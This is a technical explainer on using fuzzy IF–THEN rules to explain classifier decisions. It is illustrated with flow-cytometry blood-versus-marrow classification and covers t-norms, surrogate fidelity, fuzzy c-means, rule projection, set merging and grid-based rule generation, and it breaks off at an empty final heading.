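# Fuzzy rules in domain experts' vocabulary as explanations of classifier decisions

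## What is a fuzzy rule, and how can it explain a classification?

A fuzzy rule is an IF–THEN statement that states its conditions in words such as "high", "few" or "many". Each word has a mathematical function that gives the degree, between 0 and 1, to which a measured value fits the word. Engineers have long used such rules to build operators' know-how into control programs. Fuzzy rules can also explain the decisions of classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes. The hope is that specialists will find it easier to check a reason in their own vocabulary than a list of numerical limits.

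Haematologists, the physicians who treat diseases of the blood, sometimes need to know whether a sample from the bone marrow really consists of marrow, or mostly of circulating ("peripheral") blood that ran into the syringe. Too much blood makes leftover leukaemia cells look rarer than they are. Ultsch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *An Explainable AI System for the Diagnosis of High-Dimensional Biomedical Data*, built a system named ALPODS that answers this question, and they give an example of its reasons for the verdict "blood": "many (thrombocyte aggregates) and few (progenitor B cells)". Thrombocytes are platelets, which tend to clump. Progenitor B cells are immature forms of an immune cell that develops in the marrow. A program that printed its numerical limits for the same case would produce something like this:

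> IF more than 2.35% of events have SS < 2.5, HLA-DR < 2.2, CD13 < 2.0, CD34 > 1.1 and CD117 between 1.1 and 2.6, AND fewer than 1.15% of events have SS < 2.5 and HLA-DR > 2.2, THEN peripheral blood.

Only the limit of 2.5 for SS comes from Ultsch and colleagues; the other numbers are invented for illustration. The printed limits are exact, and anyone with the data could reapply them. But a haematologist can dispute the worded version immediately, for instance by pointing out that platelets also clump when a tube stands too long. The worded version doesn't show where "many" begins, so the function behind the word has to define that.

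### Flow cytometry and its shorthand

The measurements in this example come from flow cytometry. Cells in a liquid pass one at a time through a laser beam, and the instrument records how each cell scatters the light and how brightly it glows. Forward scatter (FS) increases roughly with the size of the cell, and side scatter (SS) with the amount of granular material inside it. The glow comes from fluorescent dyes attached to antibodies, which laboratory staff add to the sample beforehand. Each kind of antibody binds to one surface protein, or marker, so the brightness of its dye shows how much of that marker a cell carries. Most markers have a CD number ("cluster of differentiation"), such as CD45, but a few have other names, such as HLA-DR. Each object the instrument registers counts as one event, whether it is a whole cell, a clump or a piece of debris. Laboratories often divide a sample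 among several tubes, each with its own set of antibodies, because only a limited number of dyes can be used in one tube.

*Flow cytometry datasets consisting of peripheral blood and bone marrow samples* (Thrun, Hoffmann et al., 2022) provides the data for the blood-or-marrow question. There are 14 samples from Marburg and 44 from Dresden, half of them blood and half marrow. Another 50 marrow samples, half healthy and half leukaemic, are for a second task. Each sample is a table with more than 100,000 rows, one per event, and ten columns of measurements (FS, SS and eight markers) on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 6.

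To diagnose a patient from such a table, specialists plot two columns against each other, so that every event becomes a dot and cells of one kind form a cloud. They draw a boundary (a "gate") around a cloud, plot the events inside it using two other columns, and repeat this until they have isolated a population with a biological name. Ten columns allow 45 different plots, and part of a specialist's skill is knowing which few to look at.

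Experts then describe cell populations in shorthand. "CD45-" means that the cells carry little CD45, "CD45+" means that they carry a lot, and a comma between terms means "and". For example, Ultsch and colleagues describe a thrombocyte as CD45- and CD42+. A doubled plus sign, as in "CD33++", conventionally marks a very strong signal, and the word "dim" marks a weak but real one.

None of these signs has a fixed numerical limit, and authors use them loosely. In the preprint of the ALPODS paper, Ultsch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) begin the rule for myeloid progenitor cells (the young forms of several white blood cells) with "SS++". The table in the journal version has "SS+" for the same population, with the same frequencies beside it, and neither version defines "++". The published rule for progenitor B cells contains a condition on the marker CD4, but the antibody list of Thrun and colleagues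 has no antibody for CD4. The condition is probably a misprint, but a reader could not apply the rule as written.

A term can describe a single event, like "CD45-", or a whole sample, like "many thrombocyte aggregates". To describe a sample, the program calculates the percentage of events that satisfy a population's marker conditions and then evaluates that percentage. In the Marburg data, thrombocyte aggregates made up 4.2% of events in blood and 0.5% in marrow, while progenitor B cells made up 0.3% in blood and 2.0% in marrow. Fuzzy sets can be applied at either level, and in the worked example below they are applied to the percentages.

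### Fuzzy sets, labels and conditions

Zadeh (1965) introduced fuzzy sets in *Fuzzy Sets* with classes such as "tall men" and "numbers much greater than 1", which people use without trouble although no one can say where they end. Zadeh later described a fuzzy set informally as "a class with unsharp boundaries". Formally, it consists of a membership function f, which assigns to each object x a degree of membership f(x) between 0 and 1. For "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested a degree of 0 for the number 1, 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such a characterization precise but subjective. Another person could choose different degrees, but once someone has chosen them, the calculation is exact. An ordinary set is the special case in which f takes only the values 0 and 1.

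A degree measures how well a word fits a known value, not how probable something is. If a laboratory has measured the percentage of thrombocyte aggregates and they are "many" to degree 0.6, then 0.6 is how well "many" describes that percentage, not a 60% chance that they are many. Zadeh insisted that the notion is "completely nonstatistical in nature". Later practice is less strict. ALPODS, for example, calculates its membership functions as probabilities of a class given the measured value, so its labels do carry statistical information.

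A variable that takes words as its values is a linguistic variable, a term that Zadeh added in the 1970s. The share of thrombocyte aggregates becomes one as soon as somebody allows it the values "few", "some" and "many". Each of these words is a label for one fuzzy set on the percentage scale, and "thrombocyte aggregates are many" is a condition. (Whether a curve fitted to data deserves the label that somebody gives it is a matter of dispute.)

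Designers mostly choose simple shapes for the curves. A triangular membership function has two feet, a and c, and a peak at b:

> f(x) = max(0, min((x − a)/(b − a), (c − x)/(c − b)))

A Gaussian one has a centre m and a width s:

> f(x) = exp(−(x − m)² / (2s²))

On a CD45 scale from 0 to 6, the label "dim" might fit best at 3. A triangle with feet at 2 and 4 then gives a value of 3.5 the degree 0.5, and a value of 4.5 the degree 0. A Gaussian curve with centre 3 and width 0.5 gives the same values degrees of 0.61 and 0.01. Because a Gaussian curve never quite reaches zero, every rule in a system that uses such curves applies to every case at least a little, and anyone who wants to print "the rules that applied" has to pick a cut-off first.

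Neither shape works at the ends of a scale without adjustment. If "few progenitor B cells" were a triangle with its peak at 0.3%, a sample with none would count as having "few" to a lesser degree than a sample with 0.3%. Designers therefore hold the curve at 1 from the peak to the end of the scale, so the shape becomes a ramp with a flat shoulder.

### Two rules for one sample

*From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (Hüllermeier, 2017) lists what a designer still has to choose after writing down the rules: a fuzzy set for every word, an operation for "and", another for "then", and a procedure that combines the results of all the rules into one output. Its example is a set of eight rules for dyeing polyester, one of which predicts a medium colour yield when the temperature is high and the dye concentration low. The output is a number, and neighbouring rules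 blend into a smooth curve. When the THEN part names a class, there is nothing to blend, and Hüllermeier remarks that evaluation then means finding the rule with the most support, and that fuzziness only means that a rule can apply to a degree.

The operation for "and" is a t-norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* defines it as an operation on degrees that is commutative and associative, never falls when one of its inputs rises, and has 1 as its unit element, so adding a fully satisfied condition leaves the result unchanged. The two usual choices are the minimum and the product. Both go back to Zadeh, who used the minimum for the intersection of two fuzzy sets and also defined their algebraic product. Applying the t-norm to all the degrees in a rule's IF part gives the rule's firing strength, which some authors call the "matching degree", as in *Using the Choquet Integral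 in the Fuzzy Reasoning Method*. A system's rules together form its rule base.

Here is a small rule base for the blood-or-marrow question:

- **Blood rule:** IF thrombocyte aggregates are many AND progenitor B cells are few, THEN peripheral blood.
- **Marrow rule:** IF myeloid progenitor cells are many AND early progenitor cells are many, THEN bone marrow.

The rules and the sample are invented, but each ramp starts and ends at average percentages that Ultsch and colleagues report for the Marburg samples. "Many thrombocyte aggregates" rises from 0 at 0.5% to 1 at 4.2%, and "few progenitor B cells" falls from 1 at 0.3% to 0 at 2.0%. "Many myeloid progenitor cells" rises between 5% and 43%, and "many early progenitor cells" between 1% and 8%.

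Suppose a sample has 2.72% thrombocyte aggregates, 0.98% progenitor B cells, 24% myeloid progenitor cells and 7.3% early progenitor cells. The first degree is (2.72 − 0.5)/(4.2 − 0.5) = 0.60, and the others are calculated the same way. Suppose also that each rule has a weight that reflects its past reliability, 0.7 for the blood rule and 0.9 for the marrow rule, and that a rule's vote is its firing strength times its weight.

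| | Blood rule | Marrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of the two conditions | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.50 and 0.90 |
| Firing strength with the minimum | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Firing strength with the product | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Weighted vote with the minimum | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Weighted vote with the product | 0.252 | 0.405 |

The classifier labels the sample as blood if it uses the minimum for "and" and chooses the rule with the highest firing strength. The label changes to marrow if the designer replaces the minimum with the product, or keeps the minimum but combines the rules by a weighted vote. The sample and the wording of the rules are the same in all three cases.

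The minimum depends only on the worst-satisfied condition, so the 0.90 for early progenitor cells does not raise the marrow rule's firing strength. The product depends on every condition, but it penalizes long rules. Six conditions that each hold to degree 0.8 give a firing strength of 0.8 with the minimum and only 0.26 with the product, so under the product the rule would rank below one with a single condition at 0.3. Since the product of two degrees is never larger than their minimum, a firing strength of 0.4 also means something different in a system that uses the product than in one that uses the minimum.

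Even without weights, a vote among the rules and a contest of single rules can pick different classes. Keeping the product but not the weights, we can add a third rule: IF subcellular events (debris and small clumps) are many, THEN peripheral blood. These events made up 19% of events in the Marburg blood samples and 1% in the marrow samples, so a share of 4.6% makes the new rule fire at 0.20. The marrow rule is still the strongest single rule, at 0.45, but the two blood rules add up to 0.56, so a vote picks blood. Cordón, del Jesús and Herrera (1998), in *Analyzing the reasoning mechanisms in fuzzy rule based classification systems*, object to the classical method because it classifies by the single best rule and ignores what the other fired rules contribute. They propose methods that combine the fired rules.

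The choice also affects what can count as an explanation. When one rule decides, that rule is the explanation, and a haematologist can read it in one line, though a complete answer would also name the rival rule it beat. When the rules vote, the explanation is the whole tally. *Transfer learning with fuzzy decision support for multi-class lung disease classification* (2025) provides part of such a tally by listing the three most active rules for each sample image. For a COVID-19 case, they fire at 0.87, 0.72 and 0.65. The rules' conditions refer to numbered features ("F1 = High"), and the medical terms appear only in a separate column, which gives "ground glass opacity pattern" for the top rule.

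Classification with fuzzy sets still has a sharp boundary, but it lies in the comparison between rules instead of in a single measurement. With a cut-off at 2.35%, a sample with 2.34% thrombocyte aggregates fails the condition and one with 2.36% passes. On the ramp, their degrees are 0.497 and 0.503, which better reflects how similar the samples are. The program must still answer "blood" or "marrow", so some nearly identical samples will get different answers. If the display shows the degrees, the user can see when a decision was close, as with 0.60 against 0.50.

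If the display shows only words, someone must also decide how high a degree must be for a word to apply. Zadeh suggested two cut-offs. An object above the upper one belongs to the set, an object below the lower one does not, and anything between them is indeterminate. With cut-offs at 0.7 and 0.3, the thrombocyte aggregates in the example, which have a degree of 0.60, are neither "many" nor "not many", so an explanation that described them simply as "many" would be an overstatement.

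### Intrinsic rules and surrogates

So far the rules have done the classifying themselves. Such rules are intrinsic, meaning that a reader who has them, the curves, the t-norm and the method of decision has the entire calculation. Ultsch and colleagues place ALPODS in this family, among systems that base their decisions on the knowledge they display. The makers of its successor, FlowXAI, which classifies lymphomas (cancers of the lymphocytes), place it there too. As Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma*, FlowXAI uses many small rule-based modules, whose logic they can export as explicit limits on markers. A decision tree then combines the modules' outputs into the diagnosis. The marker rules are therefore intrinsic, but a reader needs the tree as well to follow the whole reasoning.

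The alternative is to leave the classifier as it is and explain it with a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to its outputs. This is useful for a random forest, which typically takes the majority vote of about 500 decision trees, too many for a physician to read. LIME, a well-known program of this kind, fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around a single case. Ultsch and colleagues used it to extract conditions from a random forest for comparison with their own rules. Fuzzy rules can also serve as surrogates.

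A reader can't tell the two kinds of rule apart by their wording. "Many thrombocyte aggregates and few progenitor B cells" could be the rule that produced the classification, or a summary fitted afterwards to a program that works in an entirely different way.

### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Accuracy is how often a classification agrees with the true or clinical label. Fidelity is how often an explanation's prediction agrees with the prediction of the model it explains, whether or not that prediction is correct. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 samples, and a surrogate gives the same answer as the classifier on 95. With two classes, the surrogate's accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on where the five disagreements fall. If all five fall on the classifier's mistakes, the surrogate is more accurate than the classifier, but it doesn't explain half of the classifier's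 ten errors, which are the cases where a physician would most want an explanation.

Faithfulness asks for more than matching answers: the explanation has to state the grounds on which the model decided. Compare these two lines:

The classifier labels a sample as peripheral blood if fewer than 4% of its events are early progenitor cells. The explanation is that the sample is peripheral blood because it has few progenitor B cells.

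Both kinds of cell are rare in blood and more common in marrow. In an ordinary collection of samples, the explanation and the classifier might therefore always agree with each other and with the true label. The explanation would then have perfect accuracy and fidelity but still be false, because the classifier doesn't use progenitor B cells. The error would show up in a marrow sample from a patient whose treatment had destroyed the B cells and their precursors but spared the early progenitor cells. The explanation would predict "blood" for that sample, while the classifier would predict "marrow".

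Intrinsic rules have an advantage here because the rule and the calculation are the same thing, but a poor display can undo it. In the worked example with the minimum and the weighted vote, marrow won by 0.45 to 0.42, but the blood rule had the highest firing strength, at 0.60. A screen that showed only the most active rule would therefore show the physician the reasons for blood under a verdict of marrow.

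If measurements always rise and fall together, a surrogate can't show which of them the classifier uses, no matter how many of their answers match. Finding out requires varying the measurements separately, for example by changing only the share of progenitor B cells in the input and checking whether the classifier's answer changes.

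## How are fuzzy rules made from clustered data?

The ramps for "few" and "many" in the blood-or-marrow example ran between the average percentages of samples of known origin. When the cases aren't already divided into known groups, a designer can use a clustering algorithm to find groups of similar cases and then turn each group into a rule. Most designers of fuzzy systems start with fuzzy c-means (FCM), where c is the number of clusters. Dunn published a special case in the early 1970s, and Bezdek generalized it.

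### Fuzzy c-means step by step

FCM represents each cluster by a centre v and gives every case x a membership u between 0 and 1 in every cluster. The memberships of one case have to add up to 1. The algorithm looks for the centres and memberships that make the following sum as small as possible:

> J = Σⱼ Σᵢ uᵢⱼᵐ d²(xⱼ, vᵢ)

The index i runs over the clusters and j over the cases, d is the distance between a case and a centre, and m is an exponent above 1 that the designer chooses. A large distance adds little to the sum if the case's membership in that cluster is small, so cases end up belonging mainly to nearby clusters.

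No formula gives the best centres and memberships in one go. For given centres, however, the best memberships follow directly, and for given memberships so do the best centres. Höppner and Klawonn (2001), in *A New Approach to Fuzzy Partitioning*, set out both updates, and the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Choose c, m and a set of starting centres.
2. Calculate the memberships: uᵢⱼ = 1 / Σₖ (d²(xⱼ, vᵢ) / d²(xⱼ, vₖ))^(1/(m−1)).
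3. Move each centre to the weighted average of all cases: vᵢ = Σⱼ uᵢⱼᵐ xⱼ / Σⱼ uᵢⱼᵐ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres hardly move.

For example, with one marker, cluster centres at 1 and 5, and m = 2, an event with a value of 2 has squared distances of 1 and 9 from the centres. Its membership is 1/(1/1 + 1/9) = 0.9 in the lower cluster and 1/(9/1 + 9/9) = 0.1 in the upper cluster.

Suppose the data contain only two other events, at 1.5 and 4. Their memberships in the lower cluster are 0.98 and 0.1. The lower centre then moves to

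> (0.98² × 1.5 + 0.9² × 2 + 0.1² × 4) / (0.98² + 0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.74

and the upper centre, by the same calculation, to 3.97. In the next round the event at 2 belongs to the lower cluster with a membership of 0.98 instead of 0.9. Different starting centres can lead to different final clusters, so careful users run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the lowest J.

The exponent m controls how much the clusters share their cases. The event at 2 would have started with a membership of 0.99 in the lower cluster with m = 1.5, and 0.75 with m = 3. According to the documentation of *fcm*, a function for the programming language R, the usual choice is m = 2, and m = 1 produces the same result as k-means, the standard algorithm that puts each case in exactly one cluster. Very large values of m push every membership towards 1/c.

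### Choosing the number of clusters

A designer can't choose the number of clusters, c, by minimising the sum J, because its lowest possible value falls as centres are added and reaches zero once every case has its own. One common remedy is the "elbow" method, which plots the remaining scatter against c and stops where another cluster no longer reduces it much. Ren, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *A Self-Constructing Multi-Expert Fuzzy System for High-dimensional Data Classification*, choose their initial clusters this way.

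Chiu (1994) proposed a quick method, now known as subtractive clustering, that estimates both the number of clusters and good starting centres for FCM. Every case is a candidate centre. Its potential is high if many other cases lie close to it:

> Pᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−4 d²(xᵢ, xⱼ) / r²)

The radius r sets how near two cases must be to count as close. The case with the highest potential becomes the first centre. The algorithm then lowers the potential of all cases near that centre, so that the next centre lies elsewhere in the data. It keeps choosing centres this way until the highest remaining potential is only a small fraction of the first centre's original potential.

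For example, take five events at 1, 1.5, 2, 5 and 5.5, and a radius of 2. The event at 1.5 has the highest potential, 2.56, and becomes the first centre. The subtraction uses the same bell-shaped curve with a somewhat wider radius, here 3, and lowers the potentials of the events at 1 and 2 below zero. The event at 5.5 still has a potential of 1.78 and becomes the second centre. After another subtraction, the highest remaining potential is 0.18, which is 7% of the first centre's potential. With a cut-off of 15%, the algorithm stops with two clusters.

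Chiu used the method to build fuzzy models of a chaotic time series and of the relation between car trips and demographic factors, and found that it compared well with slower techniques on the time series. But the designer still has to choose the radius. With a radius of 0.5 and the wider radius at 0.75, each of the five events would become a centre. The designer now chooses the size of the clusters instead of their number, which may be easier for someone who knows how much a marker varies within one kind of cell.

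### Why the memberships make poor labels

FCM gives every value a degree of membership between 0 and 1 in each cluster, and near the centres these memberships work well enough as the curves for "low" and "high". With centres at 1 and 5, a value of 6 belongs to the upper cluster with a membership of 0.96. The memberships are less suitable far above the centres, which is a problem for variables with no upper limit, such as many blood tests. A value of 20 has squared distances of 361 and 225 from the two centres, so its membership in the upper cluster is only 361/(361 + 225) = 0.62. At 100 it is 0.52. The further a value lies above both centres, the less the difference between them matters, and both memberships approach 0.5. A patient with an extreme value would therefore be "high" to a lesser degree than one with a moderately raised value.

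A third cluster makes the problem worse. With centres at 1, 3 and 5, membership in the lowest cluster falls to 0 at 3, rises to 0.05 at 4, returns to 0 at 5 and then climbs again, reaching 0.26 at 20. Höppner and Klawonn make the same objection, using the example that "young" should not fit a 23-year-old better than a 21-year-old. They add that when membership never falls to 0 and stays there, many rules apply at once, and nobody can interpret the system rule by rule. Lowering m weakens both effects, but it also sharpens the boundaries between clusters until no fuzziness is left.

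Höppner and Klawonn's remedy changes the membership update. It subtracts the smallest squared distance from all the squared distances and adds a small constant to each before comparing them. For the value 20, with a constant of 0.5, the squared distances of 361 and 225 become 136.5 and 0.5, and the membership in the upper cluster rises from 0.62 to 0.996. The membership curves now have broad regions near 0 or 1 with narrow transitions between them. Höppner and Klawonn found that the cluster centres were almost the same as with ordinary FCM.

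Requiring memberships to add up to 1 causes another difficulty. Fumanal-Idocin, Andreu-Perez and colleagues (2023) point out in *ARTxAI* that each membership tends to shrink as the number of clusters grows, even if the case hasn't changed. The requirement also hides the difference between a case that lies between two clusters and a case that belongs to neither. In *Explainable Evidential Clustering*, Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues (2025) illustrate their alternative, evidential clustering, with two clouds of points around (3, 5) and (5, 3) and two outliers at (2, 2) and (6, 6). With centres at the middles of the clouds, FCM would give both outliers memberships of 0.5 and 0.5, the same as a point halfway between the clouds. Evidential clustering can assign part of a case's support to "cluster 1 or cluster 2" and part to "no cluster", so it can distinguish cases that lie between clusters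 from outliers.

### From a cluster to a rule

Most designers avoid the awkward tails by fitting new curves to the clusters. The usual procedure is called projection. Suppose FCM has found a cluster of events with little CD45 and a lot of CD42. The designer first ignores CD42 and plots each event's membership in the cluster against its CD45 value. The plot shows a hump over the low values, and the designer fits a simple membership function to it. For a Gaussian curve, the peak can be the weighted mean of the CD45 values and the width their weighted standard deviation, with the memberships as weights. The same is done for CD42, and "and" joins the two conditions:

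> IF CD45 is A AND CD42 is B, THEN thrombocyte.

A and B are so far only curves. Somebody still has to replace them with labels such as "low" and "high".

The class in the THEN part comes from the cluster's members, at least some of which must have a known class. If the memberships of known thrombocytes add up to 180 and those of all other known cells add up to 20, the rule gets the class "thrombocyte", and 180/200 = 0.9 can be used as its weight in a vote. A cluster split evenly between two classes still produces a rule, but that rule is nearly useless.

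The idea of projecting clusters goes back to Sugeno and Yasukawa (1993), who wanted to describe a system's behaviour in words. They had a numerical output to explain, so they clustered the output values first, which gave each case a membership in an output cluster such as "high yield". They plotted these memberships over each input variable, drew an outline around the resulting hump and approximated it by a trapezoid. This produced a rule with a fuzzy set for each input and another for the output.

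This order of work can produce false rules. Suppose a patient's risk is high at both very low and very high body temperatures. The high-risk cases form one cluster in the output but two separate groups in the input. A single trapezoid over both groups would also cover normal temperatures, so the rule would be false for most healthy people. *Improvement of the cluster searching algorithm in Sugeno and Yasukawa's qualitative modeling* (2001) offers an algorithm that detects such groups, so that each can have its own rule. *Improvements and critique on Sugeno's and Yasukawa's qualitative modeling* (2002) supplied details that the original had left unclear, including how to fit the trapezoids and select the important variables, and found that these details were crucial to performance. Haghzad Klidbary (2024), in *ISY*, revised the cluster-and-project step three decades after its introduction.

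When the output is a class, there are no output values to cluster, so designers cluster the inputs. Some also skip the projection. Ren and colleagues keep only the centre of each initial cluster, give all the Gaussian curves the same starting width and adjust the curves in later training. They note that firing strengths calculated as products shrink as variables are added, until training can no longer adjust the curves properly. Systems of this type divide each firing strength by the sum over all rules, which makes the values comparable again, but a high value then means only that the rule fits better than the other rules.

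### Merging similar fuzzy sets

Every cluster casts a projection on every variable. With eight clusters and ten markers, the designer gets 80 curves, many of them nearly identical. A rule base in which CD45 has eight slightly different versions of "low" is hard to put into words. Setnes and colleagues (1998), in *Similarity measures in fuzzy rule base simplification*, therefore measure how similar two fuzzy sets are and merge those that pass a threshold. A common measure is the Jaccard index:

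> S(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity index of two curves on the same scale is the area under both curves (their minimum) divided by the area under either (their maximum). Identical curves score 1, and curves that don't overlap score 0. For example, two triangles with bases of 2 and peaks at 3.0 and 3.1 have an index of 0.82. If the second peak is at 3.5, the index is 0.39. With a threshold of 0.7, the designer would merge the first pair but not the second. Setnes and colleagues make the new set wide enough to cover both old ones and average their peaks, so the first pair becomes a triangle from 2.0 to 4.1 with its peak at 3.05. After several mergers, two rules may have the same conditions and conclusion, and the designer can then delete one.

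Two curves can each be similar enough to a third to merge with it, but not similar enough to merge with each other. The triangle with its peak at 3.1 can merge with either the one at 3.0 or the one at 3.2, but those two have an index of just 0.68. Some programs merge the most similar pair first and then recalculate the similarities. Others merge a group only if every pair in it passes the threshold. The final vocabulary can depend on this choice, and even more on the threshold. If the threshold is too low, all the curves for a variable merge into one, and the rules can no longer use that variable to distinguish the clusters.

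In *An Enhanced Approach to Rule Base Simplification of First-Order Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Inference*, Fuchs, Wilbik and colleagues remove a variable from the IF part of the rules when it has much the same values in every cluster. They work with Takagi–Sugeno rules, in which the THEN part is a formula instead of a class, and they keep the variable in that formula. This shortens the conditions, but someone who reads only the conditions would wrongly conclude that the variable does not affect the result.

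Merging fuzzy sets also changes what the rules calculate. If a designer merges the sets in the classifier itself, the rules still describe it exactly, though its accuracy may change slightly. If the designer merges them only in the displayed rules, the physician reads different rules from those the classifier uses.

### What projection loses

Projection treats each variable separately, so it discards any relationship between them. Suppose that two measurements rise and fall together within a cluster, as forward and side scatter might if larger cells also contain more granules. Rescale both so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let their correlation be 0.9. The events form a long, narrow cloud along the diagonal. If they follow a normal distribution, about 86% of them lie inside an ellipse of radius 2, measured in standard deviations of the tilted cloud. The area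 of this ellipse is

> π × 2² × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.5

The cluster's projections run from −2 to 2 on both axes, so a rule that keeps only the projections describes a square with an area of 16. The cluster fills about a third of that square. The rest consists of combinations of values that satisfy both of the rule's conditions but hardly ever occur.

Membership functions that fade towards the edges don't solve the problem. The projected rule has a Gaussian curve with centre 0 and width 1 for each variable. At the point (1.5, −1.5), each condition holds to degree exp(−1.5²/2) = 0.32, so the rule fires at 0.32 if the conditions are combined with the minimum and at about 0.11 with the product. It fires at the same strengths at (1.5, 1.5), which lies well inside the cloud. But (1.5, −1.5) is far outside the cloud, at a distance of 6.7 on the scale on which the ellipse has radius 2. Fewer than one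 event in five billion would lie that far out.

With correlated variables, projection can also cause misclassifications. If a second cluster of the same size and shape lies two standard deviations to the right of the first and level with it, the two narrow clusters run side by side and barely overlap. The best straight boundary between them misclassifies about 1% of events. The projected rules have identical curves for the vertical variable, so only the horizontal variable can separate the clusters, and the rules misclassify about 16% of events.

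A program that merges similar fuzzy sets would then find two identical curves on the vertical axis and remove that variable as uninformative. An event's vertical position alone doesn't help identify its class, but the 1% is possible only with it, because it shows where on the horizontal axis each cloud should be at that height.

When the variables are uncorrelated, the loss is smaller and depends on the t-norm. Multiplying Gaussian curves in that case reproduces a normal cloud exactly. Combining trapezoids with the minimum still leaves some empty corners, and their share of the box grows with the number of variables. A circle fills 79% of its square, but a ball in ten dimensions, the number of columns in the blood and marrow tables, fills only 0.25% of its box.

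### Rotated fuzzy sets and their price

The obvious repair is to leave the cluster in one piece. A multivariate fuzzy set assigns a degree to a combination of values:

> f(x) = exp(−½ (x − v)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − v))

Here v is the centre of the cluster and C is its covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how strongly each pair varies together. This function gives (1.5, 1.5) a degree of 0.31 and (1.5, −1.5) a degree of practically zero. The Gustafson–Kessel algorithm, a variant of FCM, estimates such a matrix for every cluster. It can therefore find tilted and elongated clusters, which ordinary FCM tends to split because it looks for round ones.

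Multivariate rules are harder to put into words. A haematologist can check the two conditions in "FS is high and SS is high" separately. The multivariate version has a single condition, "the event resembles cluster 3", which is defined by a matrix. With ten variables, each matrix has 55 different entries. A designer can instead rotate the axes to line up with the cluster and write conditions on the new axes. In the example, these would be "the sum of FS and SS is average" and "the difference between FS and SS is small". These conditions are still readable, since people think in terms of sums and differences. But with ten variables, each new axis is a weighted mixture of all ten, and few such mixtures have a name in common use.

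Medicine has names for some combinations of variables, such as body mass index, which combines weight and height. A designer who adds an established index like this as a variable recovers part of what projection loses without inventing vocabulary. In flow cytometry, a rule could also include a picture, because specialists already draw gates around tilted clouds in plots of two markers. The rule could show a tilted region for one pair of markers as a gate and give the conditions on the other markers in words. The designer can also cover a long cloud with several small clusters, whose boxes fit it more closely, but then the physician has more rules to read.

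Tilted clusters lose their advantage when they are projected onto individual variables. *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (2026) compares its own rules about a desalination process with Gustafson–Kessel clusters from pyFUME, a Python package that builds fuzzy models from data. Gustafson–Kessel clustering can follow correlations between the process variables, but the IF parts of the rules no longer contain these correlations once each variable has its own membership function.

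### Starting from a grid instead

The desalination study builds its own rules in the opposite order. It first divides each variable into fuzzy sets and then looks for the combinations that matter. The classic version of this approach comes from Wang and Mendel (1992), in *Generating fuzzy rules by learning from examples*. The designer fixes the labels and their curves before looking at any case. Together the labels form a grid, with one cell for each combination, such as "many thrombocyte aggregates, few progenitor B cells". The procedure then goes through the data once:

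1. For each case, find the label that fits best on every variable.
2. Write these labels down as a rule, with the case's own outcome in the THEN part.
3. Give the rule an importance equal to the product of all the degrees involved.
4. If several rules have the same IF part but different outcomes, keep the one with the highest importance.

The invented sample from the earlier worked example has "many" thrombocyte aggregates to degree 0.60 and "few" progenitor B cells to degree 0.60. If it came from peripheral blood, it produces the rule "IF thrombocyte aggregates are many AND progenitor B cells are few, THEN peripheral blood", with an importance of 0.36. A marrow sample in which platelets clumped because the tube stood too long might fit the same two labels to degrees 0.7 and 0.8. Its importance would be 0.56, so adding it to the data would change the rule's conclusion to "THEN bone marrow".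 This would happen even if the data contained fifty blood samples with an importance of 0.5 each, because only the highest importance counts.

Duţu, Mauris and Bolon (2015), in *A Linear-Complexity Rule Base Generation Method for Fuzzy Systems*, write that the method is sensitive to noise and has high error rates. They compared it with later versions on a smooth mathematical function of two variables, with three labels per variable. The original procedure had a normalized error of 32.5% on new points. Wang's later version, which averages all the cases in a cell and gives more weight to those that fit the cell well, had an error of 14.4%. Duţu and colleagues' own method tries the second-best outcome for each cell, keeps it if the total error falls, and then deletes any rule that makes the results worse. It had an error of 12.5%. All three rule bases had nine rules, one for each cell of the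 grid, so their IF parts were the same and the improvement came entirely from better THEN parts. A classifier could use the equivalent of Wang's correction by adding up the importance of all cases by class, and the fifty blood samples would outweigh the spoiled one.

In return, the grid provides a stable vocabulary. "High" has the same curve in every rule, and an expert can approve it before any rules exist. Rules that experts write themselves can use the same labels, and Wang and Mendel combine them with the generated rules in one rule base. With projected clusters, until somebody merges the sets, "high" in one rule may begin where "medium" peaks in another.

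The grid's boundaries, by contrast, don't depend on the data and can cut a population in half. Three labels on each of ten markers make 59,049 cells, although only cells that contain cases produce rules. *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* acknowledges that clustering methods are reputed to outperform grids, and it gives both of its models the same data and initial number of rules to make the comparison fair. It then shrinks the grid model by dropping rules that rarely fire strongly, and the cluster model by merging similar fuzzy sets.

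### Using the classes to draw the boundaries

Ordinary clusters and grid cells are formed without regard to what the classifier is for, which matters most when the population of interest is rare. Suppose a sample has 99,900 normal cells in one large cloud with a standard deviation of 1, and 100 leukaemic cells at a distance of 2 from its centre. A designer would want one cluster for each kind of cell, but k-means with two clusters splits the normal cells instead. Cutting the normal cloud in half lowers the sum of squared distances by about 64,000, whereas giving the leukaemic cells their own centre lowers it by at most a few hundred. The resulting rules therefore can't separate the leukaemic cells. FCM also tends to favour large groups.

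Methods that use the known classes place boundaries where they separate those classes, even if few cases lie on one side. A decision tree, for example, tries many splits, keeps the one that leaves the purest groups and repeats the search inside each group. Fumanal-Idocin and Fernandez-Peralta (2025), in *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, adapt this search to fuzzy sets, aiming for both sensible labels and a small rule base, which they say many existing methods don't guarantee. On standard classification benchmarks, their trees were about as accurate as the best fuzzy classifiers and took much less computing time than methods that evolve rules by trial and error. ALPODS also uses the classes when it divides the cells.

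Splitting the data by known classes finds only the differences that somebody has already recorded. Clustering can reveal a population that no one had named, which a specialist may then recognize or judge to be an artefact of the staining.

### Rules that do the clustering

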